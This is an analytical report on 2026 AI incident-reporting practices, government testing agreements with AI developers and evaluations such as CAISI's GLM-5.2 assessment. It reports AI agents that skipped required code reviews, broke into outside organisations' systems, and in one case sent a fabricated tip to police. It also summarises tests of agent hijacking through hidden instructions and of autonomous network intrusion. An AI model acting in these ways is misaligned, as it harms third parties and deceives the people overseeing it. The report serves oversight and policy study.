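The words "significant" and "implicit" also leave a lot to the company's judgement. When HelmGuard's agents skipped required code reviews, for example, one manager might have called it a control incident and another a nuisance. The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scoring among the subjects for future work. Until there is a common scale, one company could count an incident that another would leave out.

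### Who signs off and who audits

Before starting a training run, test or deployment, or restarting one after an incident, the company should assess the risks and go ahead only if senior leadership is satisfied with them. One assessment can cover several runs, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, so executives don't have to approve each one. After an incident, the company should also write a report on what happened and record why it decided to restart and what risk it accepted.

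A written decision gives investigators a record to start from if the agent causes trouble again. It also takes the choice away from a team that is behind schedule and wants to carry on. However, the executives are also responsible for the schedule and the company's revenue, and they decide how much risk is acceptable. If they decide to restart against their own security staff's advice, these practices give no outsider the power to overrule them.

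Companies should also have independent auditors and evaluators assess how well they control their agents and detect incidents. The White House accord, signed 17 days earlier, included a similar idea. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and private research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have investigated many more break-ins but may know less about how AI agents behave, so a developer could reasonably want both kinds of evaluator.

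Either kind of auditor needs the company's permission, so even one that takes no fee has some reason to soften its criticism if it wants to be let in again. The agencies could reduce this problem by asking companies to publish the audits in full, but companies could refuse that too.

### Reporting an incident, step by step

Suppose that during a test on a Friday evening, an AI agent enters a dental clinic's booking system through the servers of the clinic's software supplier, and the agent's developer doesn't notice until Monday.

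Under practice 8, the developer should tell both the clinic and the supplier, even though the supplier was not the final target. The developer should give incident handlers at both a timeline and transcripts of what the agent did. The clinic could then see whether the agent had opened patients' records, which it might otherwise have to pay an investigator to find out. The developer should also share what it has learned with other businesses involved in the work, such as an outside firm that ran the test.

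Under the first part of Practice 9, the developer should make any report that a law already requires, including reports to CISA and the police. Federal law currently adds little. Mascellino (2026) explains in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA as of November 2026. State laws, such as those on data breaches, might still require someone to tell the patients.

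The developer should then voluntarily send an account to the US institute and to the NSA's own centre for AI security. It should focus on what the agent did without authorisation and why, not only on which system it got into. An ordinary incident report might not cover this. CISA's updated form includes questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). These questions suit an attack by people. In the clinic's case, another developer would most want to know why an agent with a different job went to the booking system, so it could check its own agents for the same behaviour.

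Finally, under practice 10, the developer should share details with the public where appropriate, "as early as feasible". A developer could claim to have followed this practice whether it published a short notice within days or decided that disclosure was not feasible until it had finished a four-month investigation.

Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments so that all of them can learn. Incident reporting is a formal notification to a designated government body. Practice 9 combines the two, since its voluntary account goes to a government body, as a formal report would, but the developer decides whether to send it and what to leave out.

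The ten practices don't compel the developer to make any of these reports, and if the developer told nobody, the clinic might never find out. Reporting can expose a company to lawsuits and bad publicity, while much of the benefit goes to victims and competitors, so it is one of the safeguards that need an added incentive. Near-misses need that incentive even more. They can teach other companies as much as real incidents can, but outsiders are unlikely to discover one that a company doesn't report.

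### How long disclosure took in 2026

The dates below for Google, the Medicare portal and the Philadelphia police draw on the Mitiga co-founder's article. The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and the dates for the three organisations come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

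| Developer and affected party | Event | Discovery by the developer | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | Date unclear | 30 July, to the public |
| Google, outside systems | May | Date unclear | About four months later, when Google confirmed it |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Date unclear | 10 September, to Australia (84 days) |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face itself |
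| Anthropic, Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September (72 days) | Date unclear |

Meta's breach of an outside firm was public by 8 August, when NPR reported it, but it is unclear when the breach took place.

Each delay consists of the time the developer took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell someone. The reporting practices can shorten only the second. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and the company did not notice for 72 days. A promise to report promptly would not have shortened that time, but better monitoring, which the agencies also recommend, might have.

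How much the practices would have helped in the Medicare case depends on when OpenAI discovered the incident, and that date is missing. Prompt notice could have told Australia up to 74 days sooner if OpenAI discovered the incident ten days after it happened, but at most four days sooner if it discovered it on the 80th day. The same uncertainty affects Google's four months and Anthropic's delay over the three organisations. If the companies spent much of that time investigating something they already knew about, the practices would have made a considerable difference, because the agencies want companies to keep affected parties informed throughout the response, not just at the end.

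Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, so faster reporting by OpenAI could not have helped. The agencies also ask developers to set up a channel for receiving incident reports from outsiders. This might have shortened the four days if Hugging Face had known which developer to contact.

None of the companies ignored the practices in these cases, because the agencies had not yet published them. But the dates show that a common disclosure rule would have helped outsiders. Without the date of discovery, nobody can tell whether a company was slow to notice an incident or slow to disclose it. A developer that wants credit for prompt disclosure should therefore publish that date too.

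### Who will follow the practices

It is unclear which developers will follow the practices. Members of NIST's consortium commented on the text, but that doesn't mean they intend to follow it. It is also unclear whether the US institute has received any voluntary reports, because a company that reports to the government under practice 9 may choose not to tell the public. The institute could clear up some of this by publishing a yearly count of the control incidents and near-misses reported to it, without naming the companies.

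Companies may have a legal reason to take part. Frances Green of the law firm Epstein Becker Green, who wrote the National Law Review article and contributes to NIST's consortium, expects the practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used its AI systems reasonably. She thinks the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurers' questionnaires and demands for evidence in lawsuits. The agencies state that their text is not legal guidance, but courts and customers can still use it, as they have used other NIST publications.

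If Green is right, a developer could be held liable for ignoring the practices. A victim's lawyer might ask why it had no outside auditor, or why it waited three months to warn anyone. But someone who knew about the incident would have to sue, so a developer that kept the incident secret would still avoid liability.

The risk of lawsuits can also discourage openness. Green notes that the agencies do not discuss legal privilege, which lets a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. She advises companies, where appropriate, to run their investigations and prepare their after-action reports under a lawyer's direction to keep them protected. This is sensible for the company, but a report written to stay confidential is less likely to reach the US institute in a form that would help other developers.

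Contracts could make some of the duties binding. Participants in the May workshop wanted stronger contract terms on who must notify whom after an incident and on each supplier's responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Such terms would be useful between a developer and an outside testing firm, since the Mitiga co-founder reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner contributed to Anthropic's incidents. They would not help the dental clinic, which has no contract with the developer or the testing firm.

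NIST plans more guidance of its own, which would also be voluntary. According to MeriTalk, it may add a section on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions to its main publication on incident response, and it will examine what information companies need to share after AI incidents.

### Inquiries by bodies with legal powers

The FTC was already investigating AI companies when the agencies published their practices. It could use its power to demand documents to establish when each company discovered an incident and whom it told. Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure could not have prompted it. Hugging Face was a victim but not OpenAI's customer in the matter, so an investigation into consumer harm may leave some questions about these incidents unanswered.

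Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senate committees can subpoena documents and witnesses, which the US institute cannot do. They cannot fine a company for what they find, but an embarrassing hearing can help a bill pass. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified to Congress in October about how developers supervise their agents during tests, Johnson reports.

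A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA. The requirement would cover some of the same companies, but only because they sell to the government, as with the defence contractors that had to follow SP 800-171.

### Too late, or faster than a law?

Anthropic's earliest known breach happened in April, about a month before NIST's workshop and six months before the agencies published any practices. If companies had agreed in March on what counts as a control incident and where to report one, Anthropic could have warned the others in the spring, and they might have checked their own tests before the summer.

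It is less certain that earlier guidance would have prevented the incidents. The agencies say they built on existing cybersecurity practice, much of which NIST had published years before. Johnson reports that, according to cybersecurity experts, the companies' test environments lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring tools. The companies employed some of the best engineers in the world and did not need a government document to learn that such measures exist. They had apparently not thought the measures worth the cost or the delay, and another voluntary text would have done little to change their minds. The definitions and the request to report near-misses were new, and they would have gained most from an earlier start.

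Supporters of voluntary guidance can point to how long binding rules take. The agencies went from the AI Action Plan to the ten practices in 15 months. Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its duty to report had not taken effect four years later. The act would require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one had occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024, then missed both the legal deadline of October 2025 and its own target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the review was continuing in mid-November.

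The comparison is somewhat unfair to legislation. CIRCIA is meant for a large and varied group of companies, and MeriTalk attributes the delays partly to industry's concerns about its scope, cost and overlap with other rules. A law for the handful of companies that train frontier models would require consulting fewer people and would overlap with fewer existing rules. Voluntary guidance is also quicker partly because companies have less reason to fight over a text they can ignore.

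Congress could combine the two by passing a short law that uses the agencies' definition of a control incident and sets a deadline for reporting one. The deadline would still depend on when the company learned of the incident. If a 72-hour rule like CIRCIA's had covered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic would have had until 1 October to report it, 75 days after its model sent the tip.

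## The US institute's testing agreements with AI companies

The incident practices depend on what developers choose to report. Separate voluntary agreements let the US institute examine some of their models itself, often before release. Five American companies had signed by May 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

### From two companies to five

Anthropic and OpenAI announced their agreements in August 2024, when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. Each signed a memorandum of understanding, a record of what two parties intend to do together. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after release, joint research on risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With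 U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

Elon Musk's company xAI also signed a memorandum during the Biden administration, but neither side announced it. The public learned of it in March 2025, when Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, mentioned it on a podcast. It was unclear at the time whether xAI had ever offered its model Grok for testing, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025). A signed agreement therefore does not show that any testing took place.

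On 5 May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) pointed out that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering closer oversight of new models, including clearance before release.

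A few days later CAISI deleted the announcement from its website. According to Gold's CNN report, *'It feels like early COVID'*, the White House had requested the deletion on the grounds that the text would conflict with an executive order President Trump was about to sign. The wording survives in the version NIST e-mailed to its subscribers, and the testing continued.

### What the agreements provide

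The text of the agreements does not appear to be public. What outsiders know comes mainly from the announcements, which leave out most of what a lawyer would look for first:

| Subject | What is known | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Tests can take place before and after release | How long before release the testers get the model |
| Depth | Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards | Whether they have to, and whether testers ever get weights or internal documents |
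| Setting | Some tests can take place in classified environments | Which ones do |
| Testers | Experts from other agencies may take part | Who sees the results |
| Findings | The agreements support "voluntary product improvements" | Whether a developer must respond to a finding, and who may publish it |
| Ending | Nothing | Whether a company must give notice before it withdraws |

The outside experts give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes to work on AI and national security, according to NIST. They give CAISI expertise that a private testing firm would struggle to hire. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Testers need permission to see classified information before they can recognise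 it in a model's answers.

The missing terms on withdrawal may matter less than they seem to, because if the memoranda are still non-binding, a company can stop sending models whatever the notice period. It can also withhold a single model while staying in the arrangement. Anthropic did this when it kept Mythos 5.1 out of the UK institute's pre-release tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

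### What the tests have found

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This number is hard to interpret because CAISI has not published a list. An evaluation might be a few days' work on a minor update or a study lasting months.

The best-documented result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built. Its team later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. The team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but further work showed that an attacker could use them. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of hearing about them, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

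In this case the early access proved useful only after the release. A tester who had spent a week with the product before launch and then moved on might have missed the flaws or dismissed them. OpenAI similarly concluded that continuing work with testers can yield more than a single evaluation before release. Anthropic's cooperation also grew, from consultations to access at several stages of a model's development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

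NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits this work with concrete security improvements at both companies. These accounts come from participants, who naturally chose examples that had gone well. Still, a company gains little by inventing flaws in its own product, so it is reasonable to believe the flaws were real and that the testing led to the repairs.

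Testers who have access to a model still have to work out how to test it. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations of AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. If an agent books a flight, older methods check only whether the booking is correct, and would miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way. Kapoor thinks testers have to look at every step, according to the AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

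### Has a finding ever stopped a release?

There is no publicly known case of a finding by the US institute delaying or stopping a release, but one could have happened without being disclosed. If a test found something alarming and the developer spent three more weeks on safeguards, both sides might keep the reason private, and customers would see only a later launch date.

The events of June 2026 offer better evidence, because the government intervened against particular models that month. It imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before Anthropic took it offline, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that CAISI had only a minor role in these decisions and that its evaluations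 seem to have had little influence on them.

Others had better access to decision-makers than CAISI did, even though CAISI had the agreements, the test results and the official role of industry's main contact. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that when Amazon was worried about the safety of Anthropic's models, it went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing.

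Transformer also compared the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable. Both companies' documents list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. Some of CAISI's findings may be too sensitive to publish. But OpenAI credited CAISI by name in 2025, so the lack of credit a year later may mean that CAISI found less or was less involved in the companies' final preparations.

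### Chinese models that anyone can download

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and publishes the results. A government can buy a car and test it without the manufacturer's permission. The nearest equivalent in AI is an open-weight model. CAISI has published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and it compared Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with Kimi K2.6, another Chinese open-weight model.

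Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, as NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) records. Its staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on CAISI's own cloud servers. To make sure that they had set it up properly, they first reproduced two of the results Z.ai had reported. Some of the main scores, in per cent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

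| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | No result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking challenges | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting software in another programming language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
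| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI combined the results of 15 benchmarks and 35 models into a single scale of overall capability, using a method that psychologists developed for human exams. Each model has an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)),

so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then stretched the scale so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 on the same task, or about 91%. With a lead of 200 points, the odds are about 3.2 to 1, or 76%.

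On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a separate scale for cyber tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

A single scale can hide large differences between subjects. GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.8 on the science questions but far worse at rewriting software, so a buyer who needs a programming assistant should look at the separate scores.

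CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could misuse or trick GLM-5.2. It tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent through instructions hidden in e-mails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to the model, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than the other open-weight models but not as well as the American closed ones.

The model's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused during ten longer tasks that required building a working attack. It was also more willing than the American models to answer sensitive questions about biology. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals altogether, so these tests show only how much misuse is possible by prompting alone.

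#### Weak points in the assessment

When CAISI compared safeguards, it tested the American models with the extra filters their developers add, but tested GLM-5.2 without any. GLM-5.2 would run that way on a private server, so the choice makes sense if the concern is that a criminal might download it. But the results are weak evidence of which company trained its model to refuse more reliably, and CAISI acknowledges that Z.ai's own online service might have given different results.

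Some of the tests were also too small or too easy to support fine distinctions. CAISI used only ten attack-building tasks and 30 malicious requests, and it tried its tailored hijacking attacks on only one kind of malicious task. On the three mathematics tests, every model in the main comparison scored between 95% and 100%. The biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was right, so a model that gave detailed but wrong answers would look more dangerous than it was.

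Outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's private tests, but CAISI has a good reason to keep them private, since a developer can train a model on published questions, deliberately or by accident. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private programming test that Z.ai could not have trained on, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

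This assessment gives little reason to suspect CAISI of bias against a Chinese product, even though the office has a duty to promote American dominance in AI standards. CAISI praised the model's resistance to hijacking and used a mathematics prompt recommended by Z.ai that raised the scores by 5 to 10%.

Even this assessment depended partly on developers' consent. To measure what the American models could do at their best, CAISI ran versions that the public cannot get, with the outer filters switched off. The developers presumably supplied them under the testing agreements. If they had refused, CAISI could still have tested GLM-5.2, but it would have known much less about how far that model was behind the American ones.

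CAISI tested without the developer's consent, so it was free to publish a 21-page report that might embarrass the developer. But it also gave up most of its chance to get anything fixed, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released.

### A small office with no permanent director

The US institute is small for the amount of work it has. It had roughly 30 staff in the summer of 2026, a third as many as its British counterpart, according to Gold. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and it has borrowed another $10 million from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which brings its total for 2026 to about $15 million. The loan probably explains why Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times the American figure and the AP puts it at eight times.

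In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the institute's director, and the White House forced him out four days later. Officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

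His successor, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned after three months. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. The post still had no permanent holder in November.

In the summer of 2026 the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay away from meetings with other agencies, according to Gold. Some officials wanted to move the testing to the NSA. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the work.

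By November the White House had asked officials at the institute, now called CAISSI, to report informally to one of its offices, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more influence and money.

### What the institute has stopped publishing

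The institute used to publish the results of some tests on American models. In December 2024, for example, it and the UK institute released their findings on OpenAI's o1, along with a detailed technical report (NIST, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while agencies implemented the president's new executive order. CAISI kept testing internally, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The order set up a voluntary review of models before release, and some officials complained that it gave another group work CAISI was already doing.

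The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared about a month later, so the halt either was temporary or did not apply to Chinese models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. On 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the institute had "stopped publishing its research".

The AP's report seems to be right about assessments of named models, which are its main subject. In late November the only news item on the institute's home page was still the GLM-5.2 assessment from July. Read literally, the report is hard to reconcile with the guidance that NIST kept issuing in the autumn, such as the incident practices of 16 October, but that guidance does not show how any particular model performed in a test.

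A hospital choosing between two American models can therefore read NIST's advice but not the results of the government's tests. It could learn more from CAISI about a Chinese model than about the American ones it is more likely to buy.

### Bills to give the institute a statute

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee took up in June 2026, would write the institute's existing tasks into law. It would raise the institute's funding to $20 million, the most that the House's budget rules allowed, and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST and give it more authority. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill CAISI could do much the same as now, "but maybe a little bit better".

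A more ambitious draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million. It would take the institute out of NIST, keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license the private organisations that audit AI models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. Most Democrats did not support the draft because it would also override some state AI laws, so its sponsors tried to pass parts of it separately.

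The committee's bill was still waiting for a full House vote in mid-September. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

As Transformer describes them, neither text would let the institute compel a company to hand over a model. The first would mainly protect the institute from the executive branch, because a future president could not abolish or rename a statutory body by issuing an order. After the events of 2026, that protection would be worth having.

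### Does goodwill soften an evaluator?

Like a private auditor, a government tester that wants continued access has a reason to be lenient, even if everyone involved is honest. For example, CAISI might expect to test a company's next ten models and find one serious flaw in each. If it publishes a harsh report on the first and the company stops cooperating, CAISI will miss the other nine flaws. A conscientious director could keep quiet for the sake of public safety, and might be right to do so.

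This pressure affects what an evaluator publishes much more than what it tells the developer. A company that has invited testers in usually wants to hear about the flaws, so they can be blunt in private, but the public gets a milder version of the findings or none at all.

The US institute has depended on AI companies for political support as well as access. In early 2025 its staff were expecting job cuts from Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, and one reason the office survived was its support in the technology industry, according to Axios. In 2026 OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power, and its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* called for Congress to strengthen it. This puts the institute in an awkward position, because it partly owes its survival to the industry whose products it tests. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect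 America’s Most Vulnerable*, had already objected that CAISI's role as industry's "primary point of contact" moved it away from the academics and civil society groups that its predecessor was meant to work with.

OpenAI may still want a strong evaluator. The same document calls for a single national system for frontier safety, and a company that would otherwise answer to several states has good reason to want one competent federal tester. A favourable result is also worth more to OpenAI's customers if the tester is known to be strict.

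The reply to the worry about goodwill is that trust gives testers deeper access than a legal demand would. A law has to list what a developer must hand over, and a reluctant developer can supply only that and send every question through its lawyers. Willing engineers can explain how a system works, prepare special versions and keep talking to the testers for months. CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's cooperation during development are examples. The UK AI Security Institute also credits the depth of its access for its results.

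This is a good argument, but in every known success behind it, the company and the testers wanted the same thing. OpenAI had good reason to fix two flaws that took a day to repair. A harder case would be a finding that required six months of work while a competitor was about to launch a similar product. No such case is publicly known, so there is no evidence of what trust would achieve in one. A government could also keep a legal power in reserve and work by agreement as long as the company cooperates.

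The known interference with CAISI in 2026 came from the White House, which had the May announcement deleted, removed a director and halted the public assessments. The companies being tested are not known to have asked for any of this, and at least one defended CAISI. Critics of relying on company goodwill usually have a different weakness in mind. A power to demand models would not have helped here, because the White House would have controlled how CAISI used it.

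A fixed rule on publication would help against both kinds of pressure. The agreements could require the institute to publish a summary of every evaluation within, say, 90 days of a model's release, leaving out security-sensitive details. A company would then have to accept the rule before it knew the result, and officials who wanted to hide a finding would have to break the rule openly. Companies might refuse to sign, but the public would then at least learn something about how much scrutiny those companies would accept.

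## The UK institute and the American request to test models first

The UK institute has more money and staff than the US institute, but most of the companies whose models it tests are American. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until US agencies had tested them. It withdrew the request within weeks, but the episode showed that the institute's access depends on the US government as well as on the companies.

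### How the institute gained access

At Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments and leading developers agreed to test new models for dangerous abilities, but the agreement was not legally binding. According to Eastern Eye, critics thought the new institute might slow innovation or repeat work that companies already did. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading companies had still not let the institute test their models before release.

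Access then improved. Google DeepMind gave the institute Gemini 3 before releasing it. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on models being tested. Outsiders therefore learn of a test only if the institute or the developer discloses it.

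In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which it kept from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit weaknesses in networks around the world. The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

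### Money and staff

The government has backed the institute with £360 million, according to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That sum probably covers several years. If the institute's annual budget is about eight times the US institute's $10 million, or roughly £60 million, the money would last about six years.

The institute has "over a hundred" technical experts, according to Narayan's October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). The US institute had roughly 30 staff that summer. In November the British Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) does not break down the sum, so the institute's share is unclear.

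This money helps the UK institute run better tests, but it doesn't determine when the institute can test a model. American agencies could ask to test models first because the companies are American.

### The request

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited set of American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time the UK institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials worried that American companies were becoming protectionist. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

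RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes between access for governments, independent evaluators, and the security researchers who defend networks. Selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, while an allied government could not examine it.

Politico reported the White House's request on 24 September. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to review new models and secure its own systems before partners received them. The official said this was "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. That would mean American agencies finished reviewing GPT-6 Astra before the British testers received it, which is possible.

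Neither company would discuss the request. A British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, but the government said publicly only that the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and the companies, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The timing was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had met President Trump two days before the story broke, during a visit to the United Nations in which he promoted the institute as a leader in AI safety.

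ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* went further than Politico had. It began by saying that the institute would not get to test the companies' new models, whereas the White House had asked for a delay. But a delay can have nearly the same effect as a ban. If a company finishes a model 30 days before launch and American agencies keep it for 25, the British testers have five days, and the company's engineers have even less time to fix whatever they find.

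The Americans had reason for concern. A model that can break into networks is dangerous whoever holds it, and each additional organisation with a copy increases the risk of a leak. But the model also threatens British networks, and British officials cannot prepare for its abilities unless they are allowed to measure them.

### The reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). On 12 October Narayan announced that the institute would keep its early access. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, but he credited a summit with King Charles at which ministers had talked to technology executives.

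Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. If Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 under the same policy, the restriction had lasted at least 40 days.

Bloomberg asked Narayan how long the arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on others' technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. But he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest generation of models.

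OpenAI was sharing models with the institute again by the end of November. It said the institute had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Neither Anthropic nor the institute appears to have said publicly whether Anthropic has also resumed sharing.

### A test of hacking ability

The institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December 2026. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences.

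Each model had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. The institute gave it that goal and no further guidance, and had not planted a weakness for it to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Outcome | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
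| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That was presumably one fast run, since the median was three times as long. De Zoete said the institute had expected the test to remain unsolved for much longer.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. One important Windows protection was also off, for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's settings gave the models an easier start than the designers had intended. A well-run company with a security team would be harder to attack. But the institute thinks that a larger budget, better tools or human help could improve the models' results, so it describes its findings as a minimum.

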